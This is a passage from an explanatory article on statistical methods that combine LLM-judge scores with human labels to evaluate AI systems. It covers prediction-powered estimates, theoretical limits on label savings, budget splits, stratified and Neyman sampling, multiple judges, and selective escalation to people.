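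Chen and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 2,000 items, 20 to 200 labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. The intervals were usually 35% to 55% narrower with a tuned weight than with full weight. They also tested both weights on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The Rogan-Gladen intervals on the same data were 76 to 96 points wide. The tuned estimate's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, and the full-weight estimate's were 35 to 44 points wide. Both contained the true win rate about 90% of the time.

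That comparison leaves out the option of using only the human votes. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each sample would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' estimated error rates imply an r² between 0.02 and 0.22, so there was little to gain from adding their scores. The experiment is good evidence against using the Rogan-Gladen correction with weak judges, but it doesn't show that these judges were worth using.

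In the summary published with their ICML 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues describe the prediction-powered approach as more reliable "often, though not always". One exception, which follows from the formulas, is when the labels come from a different version of the system. Suppose a team has 200 labels for its old version, which has a true pass rate of 50%, and wants to estimate the pass rate of a new version, which is really 90%. The judge passes 84% of the new answers. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 90%, which is correct as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The full-weight estimate subtracts the judge's 10-point bias on the old version and gives 74%. A team with fresh random labels should use the tuned estimate, but a team relying on labels from elsewhere may do better with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

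### Using probability scores and ratings

A judge's probability score is usually more informative than its pass/fail verdict. If the observed approval rates in the five score bins from the calibration example are the true rates, the squared correlation (r²) between score and label is 0.44. Combined with the scores, the team's 200 labels would then give an estimate as precise as about 355 labels alone. Calibrating the scores first would raise this only to about 362. The method already corrects the average bias and adjusts the weight given to the scores, so calibration helps only by making the relationship between score and label more linear.

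A curved relationship between automated and human scores can matter more for ratings. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted items into three grades, with a continuous human score. When the grades were evenly spaced on the human scale, every corrected method gave intervals of the same width. As the top grade moved further from the other two, a single weight became less efficient, and estimating the average human score separately for each grade gave the narrowest intervals. All the corrected methods remained reliable, so a poor choice of curve only made the intervals wider.

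### Comparing two systems

Teams often care more about the difference between two systems than about either pass rate. They can estimate it with the same method by subtracting one system's score from the other's on every question. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on six sets of machine translations in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 human-scored sentences and 800 scored only by machine, and compared the results with the human scores for the whole set. Intervals from one language-model judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining the judge's scores with the human scores raised this to close to the intended 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

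The share of labels saved is again r², but r is now the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences. A judge can separate easy questions from hard ones very well and still be poor at telling which of two good answers is better. A judge whose scores ran opposite to people's could also save labels if given a negative weight, because the formula squares the correlation.

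Gao and colleagues also found that both systems should answer the same questions. Using different questions for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

### Early savings of about a tenth

Before researchers used language models as judges, they scored text with simple programs that counted words shared with a reference answer. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined such scores with human judgements using control variates. They collected 10,000 judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and found that the automatic scores reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

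They proved that no unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance than theirs, given the correlation between automatic and human scores and the noise in the human judgements, so a better formula would not have helped. The saving was small partly because the automatic scores were poor. For one question-answering system, their correlation with human judgement was 0.31, which is about 0.10 when squared.

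The other cause was noise in the human judgements, which no automatic score can predict. Chaganty and colleagues expressed the gain as

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the correlation with the average verdict of many people, and γ is the variance between people judging the same item, divided by the variance of the items' average verdicts. If γ is 1, even a perfect score only doubles the effective number of labels. In their data, perfect scores would have multiplied the labels by 2.4 to 7.3, and noiseless people with the existing scores by 1.4 to 1.7. They reduced γ about threefold by asking people to edit a summary until it was good, instead of rating it.

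The hypothetical team does not need to adjust for this noise separately. It calculates r by comparing the judge's scores with the labels it actually collects, so any noise in those labels has already lowered r.

### The limit at the frontier

Scores from modern automated judges correlate far better with human ratings than word-counting scores did, but they have another limit when the system under test is as capable as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

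The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, to show that no unbiased estimator can do better than the tuned estimate. The effective number of labels is therefore at most n / (1 − r²). The second part shows that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement rate with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score. Dorner and colleagues proved this by writing r² in terms of the agreement rate, the system's score and the judge's specificity, and checking every point where it could be largest.

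Suppose, for example, that a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is right on 90 of the answers. There are then ten bad answers, and the judge has made ten mistakes. At best, it fails all ten bad answers and its mistakes are ten good answers that it also fails. Every answer it passes is then good, but only half of the 20 it fails are bad. The variance of the labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the 20 failed answers leave 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of it unexplained. So r² is 0.44, and 200 labels combined with the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as 360 labels alone. As the system's and the judge's accuracies approach 100% together, r² approaches 0.5.

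Most judges do worse than this best case, even when they often agree with people. If 90% of a system's answers are good, a program that passes a random 90% of them agrees with people 82% of the time. It has no bias, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the human labels, so it saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge exists for any agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. The gain is also tiny when a judge and a better system answer the same yes-or-no questions and the system is right wherever the judge is. Adding the judge's verdicts then helps no more than having 12.5% more human labels.

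The theorem and the algebra above imply that the Rogan-Gladen correction never beats human labels alone when the judge meets the theorem's conditions, because the correction beats them only when r² is above 0.5.

### When the premises fail

The theorem rests on several premises, and a team can sometimes arrange for them to be false.

| Premise | How it can fail | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
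| The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system | Judging is easier than answering, or the judge is more capable | The limit rises as the judge's mistakes become rarer |
| Verdicts are pass or fail | The judge returns a probability | A similar limit still applies to the tuned estimate |
| People label a uniform random sample | The team samples some groups more heavily | The theorem applies only to groups that meet its conditions |
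| The estimate uses only scores and labels | The team also uses features such as topic or language | The proof doesn't cover this case |

Only the first premise has a large effect in practice. Dorner and colleagues generalised the theorem to a judge that makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is between 0 and 1. The limit becomes 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could multiply the effective number of human labels by up to four, and one that makes a tenth as many could multiply it by up to 20. The invented judge is wrong on 20% of answers and the system on 50%, so ε is 0.4 and the limit is five, but the actual gain is 1.6.

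A reference answer can make judging much easier than answering. If a system solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems, a judge that only has to compare its final answers with the correct ones might have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, even if it could not solve the problems itself. With enough judged answers, combining the judge's scores with the human labels would give an estimate as precise as about 16 times as many human labels alone. But the reference answers must be correct. Chaganty and colleagues had people check those in their question-answering dataset and found only 73.5% correct.

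Giving an automated judge tools has a similar effect when the tools check what people would check. For example, a judge that can look in the booking database doesn't have to infer from the conversation whether the reservation exists. Running tests helps less if people are also marking code for readability, because tests don't reduce the uncertainty about readability.

A more capable judge helps on questions with definite answers, so the limit matters less when a team uses the strongest available model to judge a small, cheap one. It helps less with preferences. When two systems are evenly matched, each wins 50% of the time, so any judge that agrees with people more than 50% of the time is already outside the theorem's conditions. But a judge with equal error rates on wins and losses still has to agree with people about 85% of the time to double the effective number of human labels, and disagreement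 between people can keep even a very capable judge below that level.

### Measured savings

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible increase in the effective number of labels from using real judges, with models from 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, pass-or-fail verdicts at least doubled the effective number only when leading models judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B, and the gain was often well below that. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled it for some systems but never fully did. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the gain stayed below double even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

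Probability scores consistently did better on MMLU. With LLaMA3.1-405B as the judge, they slightly more than doubled the effective number of labels for LLaMA3-70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge. For the stronger Claude 3.5, they less than doubled it. Results were similar within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. GPT-4 did not double the effective number of labels in any subject when it judged a stronger model, and Claude did so in six subjects when it judged GPT-4.

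Today's judges are far stronger than these, but the systems that teams want to test have also become much stronger. The theorem's limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the system's, so progress in both doesn't remove it.

Having the judge score more answers doesn't remove the need for human labels either. With 200 labels and an r² of 0.375, the invented team's interval can't get narrower than about 5.5 points, however many answers the judge scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a related result for continuously updated rankings. If the chance of asking people about a pair of models falls towards zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate can no longer improve at the usual rate, even if a judge scores every comparison.

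### When there are few labels

*PPI++* describes its tuned estimate as never worse than human labels alone, which is true if the automated scores are given the best possible weight. But the team has to estimate that weight from the same labels, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated how much error this adds. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight will differ from zero by chance and add noise. The combined estimate improves on human labels alone only if the judge is good enough to make up for that noise.

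For scores that follow a bell curve, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The table also gives the threshold for cross-fitting, a safer procedure that estimates the weight from half of the labels, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results.

| Human labels | Correlation needed | Correlation needed with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
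| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The invented judge's correlation of 0.61 is above all of these. By the same bell-curve formula, estimating the weight from 200 labels would reduce the effective number of labels only from 320 to about 317. With 20 labels, the effective number would fall from 32 to about 29, or to 26 with cross-fitting. Mani and colleagues also derived an exact formula for other kinds of data, including pass-or-fail labels, and the pattern is similar.

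The interval is a more serious problem than the estimate, because the usual calculation treats the estimated weight as if it were known in advance. Mani and colleagues proved that the resulting interval is always narrower than the one from labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In their test on protein structure predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals that were about as reliable as those from labels alone.

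Estimating the weight and the average from the same labels also introduces a slight bias, which cross-fitting removes. For the invented team, the bias is about 0.06 points with 200 labels and 0.6 points with 20, far less than the sampling error in either case.

Arawjo's software pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value and widens the interval to allow for the weight's uncertainty. It reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Gao and colleagues found that the standard significance test for comparing systems could give too many false positives when there were few labels. They recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. This test assumes that those differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and it detects fewer real differences between systems.

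## Dividing a budget between automated scoring and human checking

The calculations so far have treated the judge's 10,000 scores as free. Suppose instead that a human label costs 75 times as much as an automated score. (The study behind *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* paid clinicians in Rwanda about $9.17 per response, so at this ratio a score would cost about 12 cents.) Scoring 10,000 answers then costs as much as 133 labels, and the team's total spending equals the cost of 333 labels.

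For that money, the tuned prediction-powered estimate is as precise as an estimate from 316 human labels alone. Spending the whole budget on human labels would have given slightly better precision, because the team bought too many judge scores for the number of labels it had. The judge is still worth using, since a better split of the same money would give the precision of about 450 labels.

### The best human-checked share

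*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein et al., 2025) shows how to split a budget between automated scoring and human checking. In its simplest design, the judge scores every sampled item, and people label a random share p of them. Each item contributes its judge score, and each labelled item also contributes a correction, which is the human label minus the judge score, divided by p. Dividing by p lets each labelled item stand in for the unlabelled ones, so at p = 15% the difference counts almost seven times. The average of these contributions is an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

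Let V be the variance of the human labels, M the average squared difference between score and label, and c the price of a score as a fraction of the price of a label. Then, for each item the team draws:

- variance = V − M + M/p
- cost = p + c, measured in human labels

A larger share lowers the variance but raises the cost, which leaves money for fewer items. With a fixed budget, the variance of the final estimate is proportional to the product (p + c)(V − M + M/p). Only two terms of that product depend on p when it is multiplied out: p(V − M), which grows with p, and cM/p, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best share is

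p = √[c × M / (V − M)]

For the invented team, V is 0.25. The judge's raw verdicts are wrong on 20% of answers, so M is 0.20. The best share is √(0.20 / 0.05 / 75) = 0.23. The product is 0.224, compared with 0.25 for human labels alone, so the team gets the same precision for about 10% less money.

Calibration more than doubles that saving. Suppose the team replaces each pass with 0.75 and each fail with 0.125, the fractions of those answers that people approve. M falls to 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.156, the best share falls to about 15%, and the saving rises to about 26%. A wrong pass now misses by 0.75 instead of 1, so the labels have smaller errors to correct, even though the verdicts contain no new information. The tuned weight in the prediction-powered estimate had the same effect.

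With a budget worth 200 labels, the team would score about 1,230 answers and have people label 184 of them. Its interval would be plus or minus 6.0 points, compared with 6.9 if it spent everything on labels. With the calibrated probabilities from the five score bins, the best share of answers to label would be 13% and the saving would be 33%.

| Price of a label, in automated scores | Best share, raw verdicts | Saving | Best share, calibrated verdicts | Saving |
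|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | judge not worth its price | none | 41% | 3% |
| 20 | 45% | 1% | 29% | 14% |
| 75 | 23% | 10% | 15% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 17% | 4% | 34% |

Even a free judge could save only 20% with raw verdicts and 37.5% with calibrated ones. Making the judge cheaper soon stops saving money because the remaining cost is for the human labels needed to correct its errors.

The team has to guess M and V before it has labels, but a rough guess is enough. With calibrated verdicts, any share from 10% to 25% saves at least 24%. The original plan of 200 labels for 10,000 scores is a share of only 2%, which costs 5% more than using people alone.

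The price ratio also depends on how many human judgements the team counts as one label. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which compares judges' probabilities with their hard verdicts at equal human budgets, one dataset has five human judgements per sentence, so a budget of 500 judgements covers only 100 sentences. If the invented team had three people label each answer, the ratio would rise from 75 to 225 and the best share would fall to about 9%. If the team needs the scores anyway, perhaps to look for faults in individual answers, they add nothing to the cost of estimating the pass rate, so the team should use all of them and spend the whole budget on labels.

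Some teams start from a target precision instead of a budget. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives the number of labels they need:

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − r²)]

Here N is the number of judged items, n* is the number of labels needed to reach the target without a judge, and r is the correlation between scores and labels. To narrow its interval to plus or minus 3 points, the hypothetical team would need 1,067 labels without a judge, or 695 with its 10,000 scores. Even unlimited scores would reduce that only to 667. Extra scores help more when they correlate strongly with the labels. For a target that would take 100 labels without a judge, doubling the scores from 200 to 400 reduces the labels needed from 33 to 25 when r² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when r² is 0.1.

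### When to drop the judge

If M is too close to V, the best share is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues put the threshold at V / (1 + c), which is 98.7% of V at a price ratio of 75. That rule is too kind to the judge, because it compares the best share with a plan in which people label every item and the team still pays for the scores. A team that drops the judge saves that money too. Comparing the best share with human labels alone gives a stricter condition. The judge is worth its price only if a label costs more than

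(1 + √(M/V)) / (1 − √(M/V))

times as much as a score. For the invented judge, this is about 18 times with raw verdicts and 9 times with calibrated ones. At a ratio of 75, M has to be below about 95% of V.

Strong systems can fail this test even with a decent judge. If 90% of the answers were good, V would be only 0.09, but the raw verdicts would be wrong on 12% of answers. M would then exceed V, and the team should not use the raw verdicts, however cheap they were. Calibrated verdicts would still save about 14% at a ratio of 75.

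### Checking doubtful items more often

People can also label doubtful items more often than clear ones, a method called *active sampling*. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an item's chance of a human check should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. Above a cut-off, people check every item. Labels from items that were less likely to be selected get more weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

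If the judge gave only a calibrated pass or fail, the invented team would check 16% of the passes and 12% of the fails, and its saving would rise from 26% to 27%. The gain is small because the two verdicts are almost equally uncertain. Active sampling needs a judge that is reliable on some items and unreliable on others, and whose output shows which are which.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Active sampling reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater needed alone. But both raters in this test were language models. The expensive rater was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model that the researchers had trained on other comparisons to predict Gemini's verdicts. The result therefore shows the saving when a small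 model stands in for a larger one that it has learned to imitate, and people's verdicts are probably harder to predict.

A second test did use human labels, which recorded whether answers to questions were correct and supported by the documents they cited. Combining scores and labels worked better than using labels alone, but recruiting human labels for the items the judge was unsure about was little better than choosing items at random. A version given the judge's true error on every item did much better on several datasets, so the problem was the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty.

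The researchers took the settings for the Chatbot Arena test from comparisons between other models. When they had no such data, they estimated the settings from the expensive rater's labels on the first 200 items, and the gains were smaller. Labeling that many items would use up the hypothetical team's whole budget, so it would do better to take rough settings from an earlier version of its system.

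### Stratified sampling by score

A team that has scores for all its items can use them to choose which items people label, and it doesn't need to estimate anyone's uncertainty to do so. In *stratified sampling*, the team divides the items by score into groups, called strata, and people label a random sample from each. The team then averages the groups' approval rates, weighting each by the group's share of all items.

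The hypothetical team could label 2% of each group, or 120 of the 6,000 passes and 80 of the 4,000 fails. People would typically approve 90 of the 120 passes and 10 of the 80 fails, so the estimate would be 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. Its interval is plus or minus 5.5 points, the same as for the tuned prediction-powered estimate.

The two methods match because they use the same information. The tuned estimate corrects for a sample with too many or too few passes, and stratifying by verdict prevents that imbalance when the sample is drawn. Applying the correction within the stratified groups changes nothing, because every answer in a group has the same verdict.

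The team's calibration sample is a finer sample of this kind, with 40 labels from each of five score bins. Averaging the five approval rates gives an estimate of the pass rate with an interval of plus or minus 5.2 points, about as precise as an estimate from 360 labels alone. The same 200 labels can therefore be used both to measure the judge's calibration and to estimate the pass rate.

### Neyman allocation

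*Proportional sampling* takes the same percentage from every group. *Neyman allocation* makes the number of labels for each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its human labels, so it takes a higher percentage from groups where the human verdicts vary more. The standard deviation is greatest when people approve half the group and zero when they approve all or none of it.

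For the invented team, the standard deviation of the human labels is 0.43 among passes and 0.33 among fails. Neyman allocation would therefore move 13 labels from the fails to the passes, leaving 133 for the passes and 67 for the fails. This would lower the variance of the estimate by only 1.6%.

Allocating labels unevenly can gain more when the groups are finer. If the approval rates in the five score bins were the true ones, the best allocation would be 25, 45, 56, 49 and 25 labels from the lowest bin to the highest, which would lower the variance by about 10% relative to 40 labels each. But the team would need to know the approval rates before collecting the labels. If it relied on the judge's raw scores instead, it would expect almost no disagreement in the fourth bin, where the mean score is 0.92, and would take only 33 labels there instead of 49, shrinking the gain to about 2%.

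The groups can also be different kinds of item. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* considers 500 items that the judge predicts well (r² of 0.8) and 500 that it predicts poorly (0.3). Matching the precision of 200 labels takes at least 94 labels, with 33 from the well-predicted items and 61 from the others. Sampling both groups at the same rate takes about 101. A plan that takes 150 from the well-predicted items and 45 from the others needs 195 labels for the same precision, so compared with equal rates, a bad allocation can add far more labels than the best one saves. Across the paper's cases, the best allocation needed between about 2% and 12.9% fewer labels than equal rates, and the saving was largest when the judge's quality differed most between the groups.

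### A test on four sets of human labels

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured what each of these steps adds on real labels. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and let each method sample about a quarter of them. They could then calculate each method's error from the full set of labels.

| Dataset | Items | What people judged |
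|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two answers is better |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | Whether a GPT-4 model's answer beats another model's |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | Which of two answers is better |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer |

A Mistral model and a Qwen model judged the first three datasets, and AttributedQA came with its own automated scores. Counting each judge and each system separately, and including a second comparison within Chatbot Arena, gives 27 cases.

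The researchers first divided the items into ten bins by score and sampled from each bin in proportion to its size, without using the scores in any other way. Sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the three preference datasets, and nearly three times as high for one AttributedQA system. The benefit of the bins came from the information in the scores, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

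With the bins in place, correcting the estimate added little. Even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the hidden labels, reduced the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. Corrections that the researchers fitted to the purchased labels did less, and in many cases made the estimate slightly worse. Without the bins, similar corrections had reduced the error by 4% to 38% on the preference datasets. The bins and the corrections remove much of the same error, as in the invented example, where stratifying by verdict left nothing to correct.

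Dividing the labels unequally among bins had larger effects, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities to estimate the variation in each bin, then assigned more of the human labels to the bins that looked most variable. On AttributedQA, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

The system that gained most had five low-scoring bins in which the human verdicts were all the same, so labels there were wasted and the method moved most of them to other bins. For the system that lost most, the judge scored answers in the top bin close to 1, but people approved only 77% of them. The method cut that bin from 25 labels to five, even though the human verdicts there varied a great deal. A judge's overconfidence does little harm to an estimate from a fixed random sample, because the labels correct it, but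 it does much more harm when the judge's scores determine where the labels go.

Making the judge's probabilities less extreme, with a temperature of 2, lowered the error in 20 of the 27 cases, while making them more extreme raised it in 26.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), by a different group, Liu, Liu and colleagues, reports a more favourable result for unequal allocation. Their method has a smaller model answer each test question ten times and sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary. Each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by the sum of its estimated standard deviation and 0.75. On four benchmarks, this saved an average of 22.9% of the labels compared with simple random sampling. Because a pass-or-fail standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, the added 0.75 prevents any group from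 getting labels at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. Much of the saving may come from the grouping, because the 22.9% is measured against sampling without groups. The benchmark answers could also be checked exactly, so the result doesn't reflect the noise in human verdicts.

### Learning the allocation from a pilot

A team can label a small pilot sample instead of trusting the judge, measure how much the verdicts vary in each group, and allocate the remaining labels accordingly. But a small pilot measures variation poorly. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) proved that, for experiments with a treatment and a control group, an allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than an equal split, however large the main study is. They consider several remedies, including moving the estimated allocation closer to an equal split.

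Liu and colleagues spent at least a fifth of the budget on a pilot and compared several ways of using it. On AttributedQA, for all 19 systems, allocation based on the pilot alone gave a higher error than allocation based on the judge's scores. Averaging the two allocations beat the score-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems, with a median reduction in error of 7.4%. On the preference datasets, averaging helped in only one of eight cases.

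However, the averaged allocation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. With the pilot alone, that rate fell as low as 75%.

Part of the problem is that reusing the pilot labels biases the estimate. Suppose people would approve 90% of the answers in a group. If the pilot happens to contain only approvals, the group looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the estimate stays too high. If the pilot contains several rejections, the group gets many more labels, which pull the estimate back up towards 90%. High estimates therefore go uncorrected more often than low ones. Liu and colleagues found biases of up to 1.83 percentage points when they allocated labels using the pilot alone.

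An unbiased way of combining the labels did not solve the problem, because the estimated interval widths were also unreliable. The estimated variance was correct on average, but only because a few very large estimates offset many that were too small. The median estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true variance, and the intervals contained the true value 85% to 93% of the time.

One published active-sampling method, which chooses individual items, beat random sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but it beat proportional sampling from score bins for only four. A study that compares active sampling only with simple random sampling can therefore make it look much better than the other methods available to a team. The method also stayed within budget only on average, exceeding it in about 48% of runs.

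For a team without earlier labels from similar items, Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling from five to ten score bins. Using too many bins can increase the error. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, which has four kinds of task, using ten bins for each kind left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each and gave a higher error than using five. The invented team's five bins of 40 are a sensible choice.

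### Estimating each system well and choosing the best one

A team comparing systems needs to know how they differ, and a method that estimates most systems more accurately can still be worse at picking the best one. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 19 AttributedQA systems and 250 labels for each. Score-based allocation lowered the error for 13 of the systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels for each system, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%.

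This was partly bad luck, because the six systems whose estimates got worse included the best one, whose mean squared error rose by 51%. Better estimates for systems far down the ranking could not make up for that.

Comparisons between two systems are also more accurate when people label answers to the same questions for both. A sample of unusually easy questions then raises both estimates, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Score-based allocation chose questions that overlapped less between systems, so less of the error cancelled. This explained about 80% of the increase in the average error of a difference, though the larger error in the best system's own estimate mattered more when comparing it with its closest rivals.

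On this task, the average of the pilot and score-based allocations identified the best system in 99.4% of runs. It put fewer pairs of systems in the wrong order than proportional sampling did, but was slightly worse at finding the top three. A team with old, fully labelled data can repeat this kind of test on that data, using whichever measure matches the decision it has to make.

### Several judges at different prices

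Teams can also choose between a cheap judge and a better but more expensive one, or use both. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers judges whose scores are noisy but correct on average. For such judges, the best one for an item has the lowest product of price and variance. If one judge costs 1 cent with a variance of 0.20 and another costs 5 cents with a variance of 0.05, the products are 0.20 and 0.25, so the cheap judge is the better choice. Averaging five of its scores costs the same 5 cents and gives a variance of 0.04. Since the variances are unknown at first, the method spends part of the budget estimating them.

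This rule uses no human labels, but it depends on the judges being unbiased, because repeated scoring can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time. The researchers suggest that this assumption may hold approximately after calibration, but calibration would require labels.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) allows for bias in the judges and uses human labels to correct it. Its method, MultiPPI, first estimates how strongly the scores vary together, using a set of items that people and all the judges have scored. It then calculates how many more items each judge, or combination of judges, should score within the budget, and how much weight to give each score.

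Automated judges can be used in a chain. A cheap judge scores a very large number of items, an expensive judge scores some of them to correct the cheap judge's scores, and people label a few to correct the expensive judge's scores. This helps when the expensive judge predicts human labels well but costs too much to run on every item.

Three experiments tested MultiPPI, each with 250 labelled items. One estimated how often people prefer Claude 2.1 to GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cheap judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the expensive one. Among the simpler methods, using Flash alone was best with a small budget for automated scoring, and using both judges was better with a large one. Using Pro alone was never best, because its scores correlated with the human verdicts no better than Flash's did. MultiPPI had a lower error than every simpler method at every budget. It relied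 mostly on Flash when the budget was small and added Pro as the budget grew.

In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical proofs for mistakes, and the researchers recorded its verdict after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made the verdicts more accurate but did not remove their systematic bias, so the team would still need labels to correct it. Short reasoning was the better use of a small budget. With larger budgets, MultiPPI formed a chain, using one length of reasoning to correct another.

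The last experiment used debates between copies of a cheap model to check facts in biographies of computer scientists. Adding a participant to the debate improved accuracy more than adding a round. The reference verdicts were the majority of five judgements by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this experiment, like the Chatbot Arena test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, measured agreement with a stronger model. MultiPPI again had the lowest error, but at large budgets its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time. This shortfall disappeared when the number of labelled items grew along with the budget for automated scoring.

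## Letting the judge decide some items and sending the rest to people

Wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out in a pass rate, but each one matters when the verdict leads to an action, such as sending a reply to a customer or withholding it. In this case, a team can accept the judge's verdicts where they are likely to be right and send the other items to people, an approach known as *selective evaluation*. The team usually wants a guarantee, for example that people would agree with at least 85% of the accepted verdicts.

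### Choosing which verdicts to accept

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Give each verdict a confidence score, such as the calibrated probability that people would agree with it.
2. For each possible threshold, use the calibration set to calculate how often people agreed with the verdicts above it.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that meets the required agreement.
4. Accept new verdicts above the threshold and escalate the rest, to people or to a stronger judge.

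If the invented team has only the judge's pass or fail verdicts, it has only two levels of confidence to work with. The judge's fails are right 87.5% of the time and its passes 75%. To keep agreement at 85% or more, the team can let the judge decide only the answers it fails, so the automatic-decision rate is 40%. People would then have to read the 6,000 passes, thirty times as many answers as the team can check. Most of the passes would have to go to a stronger judge or stay undecided.

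### Whether the labels secure the promise

The team can't be sure that the judge's fails are right 87.5% of the time. Its 200 random labels include about 80 fails, and people typically agree with the judge on 70 of them. The lower bound is the true agreement rate at which a sample of 80 fails would have only a 5% chance of containing ten or fewer errors. Under the binomial distribution, that rate is 79.7%, so the team can be 95% confident that true agreement is at least that high, but not that it is at least 85%.

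A sample of 80 labelled fails supports the promise only if people disagree with six or fewer of them. With this judge, that would happen in about one sample in nine. If the observed agreement stayed at 87.5%, the team would need about 580 labelled fails to support it, or roughly 1,450 labels drawn at random.

Probability scores help because they separate clear verdicts from doubtful ones. In the five-bin calibration sample, the judge failed the items in the lowest bin and passed those in the highest, and people agreed with 95% of the verdicts in these two bins. The table starts with these bins and adds the others in order of agreement.

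| Bins the judge decides | Automatic-decision rate | Observed agreement | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest | 40% | 95% (76 of 80) | 88.9% |
| Also the second-lowest | 60% | 90% (108 of 120) | 84.3% |
| Also the second-highest | 80% | 86% (138 of 160) | 80.9% |
| All five | 100% | 80% (160 of 200) | 74.7% |

As the required agreement rises from 80% to 95%, the share of answers the judge can decide falls from 100% to 40%. A team that requires 85% observed agreement could let the judge decide 80% of the answers, but only 40% if it requires the lower bound on agreement to reach 85%.

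A better confidence score would let the judge decide more items, up to a limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of items that any method must escalate. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it is (μ − α) / (1 − α), where μ is the judge's overall error rate and α is the error rate allowed among accepted verdicts. For the invented team, this minimum is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 6%, and the team could reach it only if every wrong verdict had a lower confidence score than every right one.

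### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Trust or Escalate* and applied it to comparisons between two answers. They estimate confidence with what they call simulated annotators. They give the judge model five examples of one person's past preferences and have it predict that person's choice. They repeat this for five people and use the average probability of the favoured answer as the confidence.

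With GPT-4 as the judge, this cut the expected calibration error on AlpacaEval from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with randomly assigned preferences also lowered the error, to 0.113, so most of the gain didn't come from imitating real people.

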